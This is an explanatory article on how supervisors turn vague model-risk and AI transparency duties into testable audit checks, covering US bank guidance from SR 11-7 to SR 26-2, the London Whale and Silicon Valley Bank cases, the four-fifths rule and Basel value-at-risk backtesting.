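# Turning vague AI transparency rules into compliance tests: what supervisors ask for and what the tests find

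## How a vague duty becomes something an examiner can check

Banks, insurers, employers and lenders use statistical models and AI systems to approve loans, price policies and sort job applicants. Legislators and public authorities have responded with rules on how firms must build, describe and review these systems, but much of the wording is general. A firm must keep "adequate documentation", offer "sufficient transparency", or subject its models to "effective challenge", a phrase from US bank guidance for critical review by people with enough standing to force a change. None of these phrases specifies what counts as a pass. Someone has to define that before an inspection can end in a finding, and the definition largely determines whether the inspection can catch a bad model.

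Supervisors usually turn a vague duty into something that can be checked. They are public authorities, such as a central bank or a state insurance department, that oversee firms continuously and can examine their records. The staff who inspect firms are called examiners. An examiner can open a firm's files even if nobody has complained about it, whereas a court has to wait for someone to bring a case.

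Supervisors work with texts of different legal weight. A binding rule is a statute or a regulation adopted under one, and a firm that breaks it can face a penalty. Guidance sets out what a supervisor expects or regards as good practice. The US banking agencies have put this difference into formal rules. The Federal Reserve Board (2021) explained that guidance lacks the force of law and that the agencies take no enforcement action based on it. The FDIC (2021), which insures bank deposits, adopted a matching rule. Banks still have reason to follow guidance, since an examiner may be able to show that a failure to follow it also breaches a binding duty, such as the duty to run the bank soundly. Insurance departments issue a rough equivalent, called a circular letter, to the insurers they oversee, usually to explain how they interpret a statute already in force.

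Many of these texts are principles-based rules, which state an aim and let the firm choose how to meet it. This is partly because techniques change faster than regulations, and partly because a bank with a thousand models and a credit union with one purchased scorecard can't sensibly keep the same files. Financial auditors have long worked with this problem. Under *AS 2201*, the internal controls standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US listed companies, a small company with too few staff to separate duties may reach the same objective by other means, and the auditor judges whether those means work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds another reason for such rules that is specific to AI. Developers can train very different models on the same data, so they can easily satisfy a strict rule about the properties of training data with a model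 that still misbehaves.

A vague duty leaves it unclear what counts as compliance. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes auditors who must each work out their own procedure, with uneven quality and a risk of liability for false assurance. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues work at BABL AI, which performs such audits, so they know the problem first-hand but also have a commercial interest in a standard method.

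### Six steps from wording to consequence

In this example, a bank that uses a model to score loan applicants must have "documentation adequate to understand the model". The bank and its numbers are invented. Getting from the phrase to a finding takes six steps.

1. Wording. The phrase leaves open who must understand the model, and how well. A customer, a director and a statistician would each need a different document.
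2. Control objective. Auditors use this term for the aim of a control, which addresses the risk that the control should reduce; the definition comes from the AICPA (2019), the US accountants' professional body. Here the risk is that the developers leave and nobody else can find a fault. The objective might read: a qualified person who did not build the model can work out from the file how it turns an application into a score, and where the score is unreliable.
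3. Artifact. This is the document, log, dataset or test result that the firm must be able to produce. The bank needs a model document covering data, variables, method and known limits, along with the code and a sample of past applications.
4. Check. The examiner hands the file to a specialist, who tries to recompute the scores of 200 past applicants.
5. Pass criterion. At least 195 of the 200 scores must match the bank's own to within one point, and the specialist must be able to explain the rest.
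6. Consequence of failing. The bank must repair the file within 90 days or stop using the model.

Another official could start from the same phrase and choose "the file is complete" as the objective, a template with twelve headings as the artifact, and "no heading left blank" as the criterion. This also reads the words in good faith, but a bank could pass the test with twelve paragraphs of filler.

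Lam and colleagues give a usable standard for the fifth step. They define audit criteria as verifiable conditions, all of which a system must meet to count as compliant. Each must be clear enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from the evidence available. They turned New York City's law on hiring software into fourteen such criteria, but one calls for "appropriate evaluation of relevant risks", which is still vague. Any translation probably leaves some need for judgement, but the steps can ensure that a trained person exercises it on specific evidence.

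The sixth step deserves as much care as the others, because a firm with something to hide may prefer a fine for missing records to handing them over. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978 to govern hiring tests, address this problem. The version in the regulations of the EEOC (2024), the federal employment discrimination agency, requires employers to keep data on how their selection procedures affect each race, sex and ethnic group. If an employer has not kept the data and employs fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest, the agencies may infer from these two facts that the procedure harms that group.

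### Four kinds of check

A presence check tests whether a required artifact exists and has its required parts. It takes little effort, and an examiner without statistical training can apply it to hundreds of firms. It catches firms that never did the work and have nothing to show, but it doesn't test whether a document is true.

In a consistency check, the examiner tests whether an artifact agrees with itself, with other records and with what the firm did. If the bank's model document lists 14 variables and the code reads 17, or the reviewer's approval is dated after the launch, something is wrong. This check finds stale files, copied files and reviews that were recorded but never done. It misses an error that the firm has repeated in every record.

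Re-performance means independently repeating a firm's calculation or test to check the result. It suits the phrase about documentation particularly well, because the file is inadequate if a specialist can't reproduce the scores from it. How much re-performance proves depends on who repeats the work. Lam and colleagues allow an auditor to watch the audited firm re-run its own computation in an interview, which would expose an invented number but leaves the firm in charge of the data and the code. Even fully independent re-performance won't reveal that a bank chose a bad method, because a specialist who follows the file will get the same bad answer.

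An outcome test compares a system's outputs with what happened in the world or to the people affected. If a bank predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 9% did, it can't hide that gap with well-written documents. But outcome tests need time and data, bad luck can look like a bad model, and the result doesn't identify the cause. They also don't cover every duty. A model that nobody can explain may predict well for years, and an outcome test wouldn't reveal that its documentation is useless.

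The most common outcome test in discrimination rules uses the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer's software passes 100 men and 35 women to interview. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, from the same 1978 guidelines, the agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so this employer would have to justify the procedure.

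The test is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines contain exceptions in both directions. If five of ten men and three of ten women succeed, the ratio is 0.6, but one more successful woman would raise it to 0.8. The agencies may therefore disregard a low ratio that is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 45%, the ratio passes at 0.9, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance and can still count as adverse impact if it matters in practice.

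The legal footing of the rule weakened during 2026. On June 9, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers to discriminate by race. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its regulations. The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still face claims over unequal results, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The employment commission has sent its proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but no final rule appears to have followed by early December. Other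 authorities can keep using the rule's arithmetic even if the guidelines are repealed.

### Design, operation and access

Most duties to document and review are duties to run a control, meaning a routine that should prevent or catch errors. Auditors test a control's design and its operation separately. The design is sound if the routine would prevent or catch the errors that matter when competent people with the necessary authority follow it as written. The control is operating if the people responsible for it do follow it and have that competence and authority. Suppose the invented bank has a policy that no model goes live until an outside reviewer has approved its file. The design may be sound, but if one reviewer approved forty files on a Friday afternoon, the control is not operating, and an examiner can't discover that from the policy alone.

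The PCAOB ranks the evidence an auditor can gather on such questions, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, observing them, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. Asking alone is never enough. The ranking is based on professional judgement about what each method ordinarily yields, not on a count of the faults each one finds. Under the standard, an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control fails than to conclude that it works, a principle that also applies well to models. Forty approvals in an afternoon may be enough to conclude that the bank's control fails, but an examiner who saw forty careful-looking approvals would still need to investigate further before concluding that it works.

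A clean result also can't replace a test of the control. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an organisation of the US auditing profession, notes that an auditor can't infer that a control is effective merely because other tests found no errors in the accounts. Similarly, a bank's model may have performed well because the review process was good, or because the bank happened to have good developers.

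An examiner's conclusions also depend on how much access the firm gives. Cen and Alur compare access to the training data, to the training procedure, to the model's "skeleton" (its structure without the learned numbers) and to the finished model. Any one of the first three is consistent with many possible models, which may differ in accuracy and fairness. An examiner with such access can spot obvious flaws and catch a firm whose description contradicts its design, but can't establish how the system behaves. To do that, the examiner must at least be able to choose inputs and observe the outputs (black-box access), which Cen and Alur compare to crash-testing a car.

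One argument for black-box testing is that its results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This holds only if the examiner queries the same system that customers use, under conditions that the firm can't recognise and treat differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test. Black-box access also doesn't show what the developers intended, what they knew or whether they followed good practice. An investigator needs records to answer those questions, all of which can matter for liability.

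### Detection rates and false alarms

A strict, expensive and well-documented test can still miss most of the faults it is meant to find. The measure that matters is the detection rate, the share of real faults that the test finds. This has to be weighed against false alarms, cases where the test flags a firm that has no fault. In the following invented example, 20 of 100 firms have a real fault in a model.

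| | Document check | Re-performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms flagged | 10 | 18 |
| Faulty firms among those flagged | 2 | 15 |
| Detection rate (out of 20 faulty firms) | 10% | 75% |
| False alarms (out of 80 sound firms) | 8 | 3 |
| Faulty firms that pass | 18 | 5 |

The document check here flags ten firms, two of them faulty, which is no better than the average result of picking ten firms at random. The check therefore doesn't help an examiner detect faulty firms, but it would still produce ten findings, ten repair plans and a paragraph in an annual report.

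Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the auditor's threshold corresponds to a rate of false alarms or of missed faults. Changing the pass criterion changes both rates. If the examiner of the invented bank required 199 matching scores out of 200 instead of 195, more faulty files would fail, but so would more sound ones. The test's starting assumption works like a legal presumption, in that whoever disputes it must prove it wrong. A supervisor who presumes compliance must therefore prove a fault, while one who presumes non-compliance can leave the firm to prove that it complies.

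The invented example assumes 20 faulty firms, but in practice nobody knows the number. Supervisors can count the faults their examiners found, but they can't calculate a detection rate without knowing how many faults existed. They can get better evidence by applying a stronger check to firms that have already passed a weaker one, or by planting known faults and seeing who notices them.

### The argument over documentation

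Defenders of documentation duties argue that they do more than help detect problems, because writing down why a model uses a variable forces somebody to have a reason. Cen and Alur report that around 2017 one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally amplified emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. They suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have pushed the company to justify the weighting or drop it. This is a reasonable conjecture, but it concerns only one case. A stronger argument is that records make other checks possible. Nobody can compute an impact ratio for an employer that never recorded who applied, or repeat a calculation after the firm has deleted the data.

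The sceptical view comes from the study of organisations. In the 1990s, the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audit had spread partly because it produces comfort, and that organisations learn to make themselves auditable without necessarily doing the work well. Lam and colleagues borrow Power's phrase "regress of mistrust" to describe how trust shifts from the audited firm to its auditor, who then needs auditing too. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how US employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without specifying what employers must do. Employers wrote policies and set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. On Edelman's account, judges came to accept these structures as signs of compliance, often without asking whether they changed how anyone was treated. This is symbolic compliance, and in Edelman's version the regulated firms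 end up defining what counts as a pass.

Both views can be right about different artifacts. Much depends on how hard it is for a firm with a bad model to produce a file that passes. Filling in a template takes almost no effort, especially now that a language model can draft the text in minutes, so good and bad firms will look alike. If the file must let a stranger recompute the scores, a firm that never understood its own model has to do the missing work or forge the data. Forgery is risky, and it turns a weakness in documentation into fraud.

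## US bank guidance on model risk, from SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies and many state-chartered banks, issued the much broader *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number on the Federal Reserve's covering letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. In April 2026, the three agencies withdrew it and issued a shorter replacement, SR 26-2.

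SR 11-7 and SR 26-2 both concern model risk, the harm that can follow when a bank bases decisions on model outputs that are wrong or misused. The model may contain a mistake, or the bank may apply a sound model to a market it wasn't built for.

### The records behind SR 11-7

Under SR 11-7, a model inventory was a firm's list of its models in use, in development and recently retired, and one party had to keep it for the whole firm. The agencies suggested recording each model's purpose, actual use, restrictions, inputs, outputs, last update and exceptions to policy, along with the people responsible and the dates of past and planned validations. An examiner can make findings from this list without knowing any statistics, for example if the mortgage desk runs a pricing model that isn't on it or a planned validation is eight months overdue.

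The agencies set a testable standard for development documentation, which had to be detailed enough for people unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. They conceded that documentation takes time and that developers who know a model well may not see the point of it, so they told banks to provide incentives for writing it.

Validation is a review of whether a model works as intended and where it fails. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted it done by people who neither developed nor used the model and had no stake in the verdict. Developers could do some of the work if an independent party then reviewed it critically. In their report, validators had to state which aspects of the model they had examined, what deficiencies might appear under different economic conditions, and whether the bank needed to adjust the model or add other controls.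 If they found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model or use it only under very tight constraints until it had fixed them. Banks also had to review every model at least once a year.

Validation included outcome tests, which the agencies called outcomes analysis. In back-testing, the best-known form, the bank compares forecasts with results from a period the developers did not use to build the model. When back-testing would need decades of data, as it might for a model of 30-year mortgages, the bank should also track early warning measures from soon after launch. The agencies recommended monitoring overrides too, meaning cases where staff ignore or alter the model's output. Frequent overrides, or overrides that regularly improve on the model, suggest that it needs rebuilding.

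Effective challenge is harder to document. The agencies wanted it to come from objective, informed people, and they said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. As evidence of influence, they suggested a pattern of cases where the bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of validation. An examiner can look for that pattern by comparing the validators' list of issues with the history of changes to the models, rather than relying on meeting minutes that show people asked good questions.

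The guidance set no numerical pass mark. Each bank set its own thresholds for acceptable error and its own policy on when a model could go live, and had to follow both. A bank could therefore set lenient thresholds and comply with them.

### From examination question to required repair

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a booklet of about a hundred pages in the agency's examination manual, the *Comptroller's Handbook*, turns the guidance into instructions for examiners. Under its procedures, examiners start with existing records, such as audit reports, lists of unresolved issues, policies and board minutes. They then ask management what has changed since the last visit, including staff, data, vendors and markets, and decide with colleagues whether to bring in specialists from the OCC's economics department.

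The examiner then rates the quantity of each associated risk as low, moderate or high, and the quality of the bank's risk management as strong, satisfactory, insufficient or weak. To reach the second rating, the examiner works through long lists of questions, such as whether the bank's policies include standards for an inventory, whether they set acceptable discrepancies between a model's outputs and actual results, and whether they cover the validation of AI models whose parameters change as new data arrive.

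Most of the questions about policies are presence checks. Other parts of the booklet direct examiners to look at practice, such as whether management considers rebuilding a model after poor back-testing results. Even there, examiners mainly assess the bank's own testing, and repeating those tests isn't a routine step in these procedures.

The booklet's approach to money-laundering models comes close to measuring a detection rate. Nobody knows how much suspicious activity passes through a bank, so the usual back-test may be impossible. Banks can instead sample transactions that the model did not flag. Suppose a model's alerts lead to 500 confirmed cases and leave a million transactions unflagged. Staff review a random 1,000 of the unflagged transactions and find two that are suspicious. That suggests about 2,000 missed cases and a detection rate of 20%. But because the sample contained only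 two suspicious transactions, the true number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from a few hundred to about 7,000.

An examiner who finds a serious weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention", or MRA. The OCC and FDIC describe MRAs in the Federal Register (2026) as concerns that warrant presentation to the board and that the bank must act to correct. Until 2026, OCC policy allowed an MRA when a practice departed from sound governance, internal control or risk management and could harm the bank. The examiner had to state the concern, its cause and consequence, the expected correction and management's commitment to make it.

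For a hypothetical credit model, those entries might say that the bank used the model for 14 months without validation because it has only two validators for 90 models. An error could therefore have distorted its loss reserves. The bank must validate the model by June, and the chief risk officer has agreed to do so. The finding is based on a missing record, and nobody has yet shown that the model is wrong. Findings of this kind were bankers' main complaint about MRAs and the agencies' main reason for changing the rules in 2026.

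### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. A trader in London had built up positions so large that rivals nicknamed the trader "the London Whale". The bank's own task force reported on the losses in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a longer report in March.

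In January 2012 the office was over its limit for value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of trading days. At the end of the month it switched to a new model, and the reported figure fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate report, although the positions had not become safer. The lower figure ended the breach and gave the traders room to add to their positions.

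JPMorgan had an independent Model Review Group, as SR 11-7 called for, and the group examined and approved the new model. The group knew that staff ran the calculation through a series of spreadsheets, copying and pasting data by hand, and it attached an action plan to its approval. The investment office never completed the plan. The task force also found that the developer had not built a value-at-risk model before and that the reviewers accepted limited testing. It thought the office's pressure for a quick decision may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook operational flaws.

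As losses mounted that spring, the bank looked again and found errors in the spreadsheets. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved the result. The task force concluded that this probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the value-at-risk. In May the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

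This file would have passed a presence check because it contained a review, an approval and an action plan. A consistency check on the plan's open items would have prompted a question, and re-performance with independently written code would very likely have exposed the formula. But the reviewers had already recognised a serious weakness in how the model ran and let the business use it anyway, so in the auditors' terms the bank's control was reasonable in design but failed in operation. The 2011 guidance closely fits this case, warning that spreadsheets built by users are "particularly prone to model risk".

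According to the Senate report, the bank had also disclosed the breached limits and the change of model to the OCC in its regular reports, but OCC staff did not question them. In December 2010, the OCC had issued an MRA requiring the same office to document its investment decisions better. The head of the office objected strongly, and the OCC did not check whether the bank had complied. After the losses, in its January 2013 order, the OCC listed the development and implementation of models among the bank's failings. US and UK authorities fined JPMorgan about $920 million that September.

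### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. It had invested much of its money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. But its customers, mostly technology companies and their investors, could withdraw their deposits immediately. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its own supervision describes what the bank's models showed.

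One of those models estimated how the bank's economic value would change if rates moved. The estimate depended heavily on how long depositors were expected to leave their money in the bank. When market rates rise, a bank gains from deposits on which it still pays little, and it gains more the longer those deposits stay. Assuming a longer stay therefore increases the modelled gain on deposits, which offsets more of the modelled loss on bonds.

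The bank had breached its own limits on this measure on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it lengthened the assumed life of its deposits, which lowered the reported risk without changing the balance sheet. Over the same period it removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates.

The bank supported the change with a consultant's deposit study and in-house analysis, but the Federal Reserve's reviewers judged the assumption unsubstantiated. The deposits had grown very recently, the bank had little history for them, depositors tend to leave sooner when rates rise, and the bank's customers were unusual. The study would have satisfied an examiner who asked only whether the bank had documented its reasons. An outcome test would have been more useful, since the bank's deposits fell from about $198 billion at the end of March 2022 to $173 billion at the end of December.

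In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, the risk that later destroyed it. They were slow to require a fix, issuing no formal finding on it until November 2022, when they sent an MRA about the bank's modelling of that risk. They also planned to downgrade its rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they finished. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers.

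### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is 12 pages long, down from 21 for SR 11-7. The OCC issued the same guidance through a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin also rescinded the 1997 guidance on credit scoring and the 2021 examination booklet, without naming a replacement for the booklet.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
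| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks concerned | All supervised banks, with simpler steps for those with few or simple models | Mainly banks above $30 billion in assets, and smaller ones with significant model risk |
| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that applies theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates | Only "complex" methods; excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
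| Inventory | Banks should keep one; suggested contents listed | "Common industry practice"; enough information to understand the risks |
| Documentation | A person unfamiliar with the model can understand it | "Adequate" documentation helps risk management |
| Use before validation | Possible where data or other limits prevent validation, with compensating controls | Possible in cases such as urgent business need, with attention to limits and controls |
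| Routine review | At least once a year | Varies with the model and its use |
| Evidence of influence | A pattern of models changed after validation | Challengers need standing and influence; no evidence suggested |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

Some of these changes are smaller than they appear. The old guidance also allowed banks to use an unvalidated model, and under the new guidance they should still inform the people concerned and consider limits on its use. But the example of an acceptable reason has changed from a shortage of data to "an urgent business need", which JPMorgan's investment office would have claimed to have in January 2012. The Federal Reserve also removed the instruction to stop using or tightly restrict a model with significant deficiencies, as well as the warning about spreadsheets. A value-at-risk model run in a spreadsheet still counts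 as a model because it is based on statistical theory.

SR 26-2 cuts the guidance on documentation more than any other part. SR 11-7 had three paragraphs on it and a usable criterion, that someone unfamiliar with the model should be able to understand the documentation. SR 26-2 has two sentences, which mention continuity of operations, tracking recommendations and repairing models. A bank could satisfy them with a file that only its author understands, and an examiner would no longer have an agency text that describes what is wrong with the file. Banks can still keep the older standard, and large banks that have spent fifteen years building validation departments probably won't dismantle them quickly.

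SR 26-2 keeps other parts of the earlier guidance in shorter form. Banks should still compare outputs with real outcomes, validate models bought from vendors and consider risks that several models share. The definition of effective challenge is nearly unchanged. The new guidance also explains more clearly where a bank should concentrate its effort. A model's materiality depends on its purpose and how much business relies on it. For immaterial models, a bank may do little more than identify them, monitor their performance and watch for conditions that would make them material.

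The agencies attributed the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. They wanted banks to fit their practices to their own risks, and they considered the ordinary governance of most banks below $30 billion sufficient for the models those banks use. The case for relief is strongest for small banks. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate models every year, which suggests that some banks or examiners had read SR 11-7 as a fixed checklist despite its language about proportionality.

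### When an examiner can still object

Under SR 26-2, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote to that sentence cites the agencies' 2021 rules on the role of guidance, which already told examiners not to criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. The footnote also preserves supervisory action for violations of law and for "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. Examiners' remaining power to act therefore depends on the definition of "unsafe or unsound", which the OCC and FDIC changed four months after SR 26-2.

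Their rule took effect on November 2, 2026. The definition in the Federal Register says that an unsafe or unsound practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. The practice must also have already materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or be likely, if it continues, to cause such harm or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. For an MRA, the harm can be less probable. It is enough that an examiner could reasonably expect it under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions.

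Examiners can also issue an MRA for an actual violation of a banking-related law. The agencies intend to do so only for substantive violations, such as those that form a pattern or have more than a minimal effect on customers or on the accuracy of the bank's books. A lending model that breaks the Equal Credit Opportunity Act could qualify. For anything less, an examiner may offer an observation, which the agencies cannot treat like an MRA.

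The Federal Reserve did not join the OCC and FDIC's rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

The OCC and FDIC said their purpose was to have examiners put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. Supporters among the 36 commenters complained that a high share of findings concerned non-financial risks and that bank staff spent more and more time satisfying examiners. Opponents replied that weak policies and procedures are leading indicators of financial trouble. The agencies answered that these commenters had not shown the link and that the claim did not match supervisory experience.

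The case of Silicon Valley Bank offers some support to both sides. The bank had 31 open findings, which is good evidence that findings can pile up without fixing the main problem. The agencies also argue that the new standard would have allowed examiners to act, because anyone could reasonably have foreseen in 2022 that interest rates would rise considerably. That seems right, but examiners could also have acted under the old rules, and they acted late. An assumption about deposits also made the bank's risk disappear from its reports, and examiners usually find a bad assumption by reading the documentation and asking what supports it.

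The London Whale is a harder case for the new standard. Under it, an examiner who objected in January 2012 to hand-copied spreadsheets and an unfinished action plan would have had to argue that these could reasonably be expected to cause material harm to the finances of one of the world's largest banks. JPMorgan absorbed the $6.2 billion loss and still reported a record annual profit of $21.3 billion. The agencies accept that a technical weakness can meet the standard when it is clear how it would cause financial damage, and they give unpatched computer systems as an example. It is less obvious how a faulty risk model would cause such damage, especially when the fault makes the portfolio look safer.

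Better data could settle part of this argument by showing how often MRAs about models came before losses, how often no losses followed, and how many losses came without an MRA. But MRAs are confidential, so outsiders can't count them. Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) notes that even the OCC's manual on issuing them was not public until August 2026.

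The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap the higher bar for examiners to criticize banks, saying it could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### Generative AI outside the guidance

SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, but excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should use their existing risk management and governance to decide what controls these tools need.

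Critics responded that this leaves banks to work out the hardest cases alone. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an article in the trade newspaper American Banker, made this point about AI agents in particular. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in the same newspaper, argued that banks must still address the risks whatever the guidance covers. The footnote on unsafe practices gives that view legal support, but it doesn't tell a bank what would count as adequate testing of a chatbot.

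According to the OCC bulletin, the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally, and in particular on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026, so only these broad topics are known.

By June, examiners were already asking about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state bank supervisors, whose members oversee about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some suitable tools. State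 attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had excluded agentic AI from their guidance that year, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

The OCC then published a framework for its own examiners on November 4. Following an executive order, OCC (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" for what it previously called AI. It sets out sixteen components, including permitted use, human oversight, testing and documentation. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. A basic rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. In this respect, the framework improves on SR 26-2, which excludes most rule-based software from its definition of a model.

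The framework also brings back some of the older records, but as options. A bank may document what an agent is for, what it must not do, which data and systems it can reach and when a person must step in, and may link these limits to its inventory, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). An examiner could compare such a record with the agent's logs and permissions, which would be a good consistency check. But the framework uses "may" and "could" throughout, and Morrison Foerster point out that it creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards for banks. If a bank has no record of what its payment agent is allowed to do, the examiner can make an observation, but to require a fix through an MRA, the examiner must show a violation of law or a reasonable expectation of material financial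 harm.

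## Numerical tests of banks' capital models

SR 11-7 called for banks to compare forecasts with outcomes but let each bank set its own pass mark. The international rules on bank capital include a common pass mark, at least for models of trading losses. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much they need if their supervisor approves, so a bank can save money with a model that understates its risks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose members are central banks and supervisors, writes standards that countries put into their own law. When it first allowed these models in 1996, it attached a numerical test.

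### Counting exceptions

The test applies to value-at-risk. If a bank reports a one-day value-at-risk of €10 million at 99% confidence, it should lose more than €10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. The figure does not measure how far the loss on such a day would exceed €10 million.

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out the procedure. At the end of each day, the bank estimates value-at-risk for the positions it holds, then compares the estimate with the next day's profit or loss. If the loss exceeds the estimate, the day counts as an exception. Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the past twelve months, or about 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in that period.

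The number of exceptions affects how much capital the bank needs. The basic requirement was at least three times the bank's ten-day value-at-risk, and exceptions raise that multiplier.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Added to the multiplier of 3 | Supervisor's starting assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 0 to 4 | Nothing | The result gives no reason for concern |
| Yellow | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 | The increase applies unless the bank can show that its model is sound |
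| Red | 10 or more | 1.00 | The model has a problem, and the increase is automatic |

The first step is sized to raise the estimate's coverage to 99% of days. Five exceptions in 250 days is 2%, so the bank's estimate covered only 98%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the estimate must rise by about 14% to cover 99%, and 14% of 3 is roughly 0.4.

Banks must also document and explain each exception. A bank in the yellow zone may have been unlucky, or it may have recorded an overseas office's positions incorrectly, in which case the increase should apply and the model may need repair. In the red zone, the Basel Committee allowed leniency only in the most extraordinary circumstances, such as a sudden and lasting change in how markets behave.

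The test's outcome also depends on which profit figure the bank uses. A bank's actual daily result includes fees and the effects of trades made during the day, which value-at-risk does not cover. Fee income can offset trading losses and so hide a faulty model. The Committee therefore urged banks to also run the test on a hypothetical result, the profit or loss they would have made if their positions had not changed since the previous evening.

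### What 250 days can show

Suppose that the probability of an exception is p on every day and that the days are independent. The probability of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is then

P(k) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For an accurate model, p is 0.01. The probability of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1%, and the probability of exactly one is 250 × 0.01 × 0.99^249, or 20.5%. Two, three and four exceptions add 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These come to 89.2%, so an accurate model will produce five or more exceptions about 11% of the time. The same calculation for faulty models gives the other rows of this table.

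| True exception rate | Green | Yellow | Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

With a threshold of five exceptions, a model with a true exception rate of 2%, twice what it should be, still has a 44% chance of a green result. For a model with a 3% rate, the chance is 13%. Raising the threshold to seven would cut the false alarm rate from 10.8% to 1.4%, but 37.5% of the models with a 3% rate would then pass. The Basel Committee concluded that no single threshold keeps both kinds of error low, so it has a yellow zone where the supervisor asks for more evidence.

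More data would make the test more accurate. Over 1,000 trading days, a test that rejects models with 15 or more exceptions would wrongly reject about 8% of accurate models and miss only about 10% of those with a 2% exception rate. But collecting that much data takes four years, during which the bank may rely on a bad model or replace its model several times.

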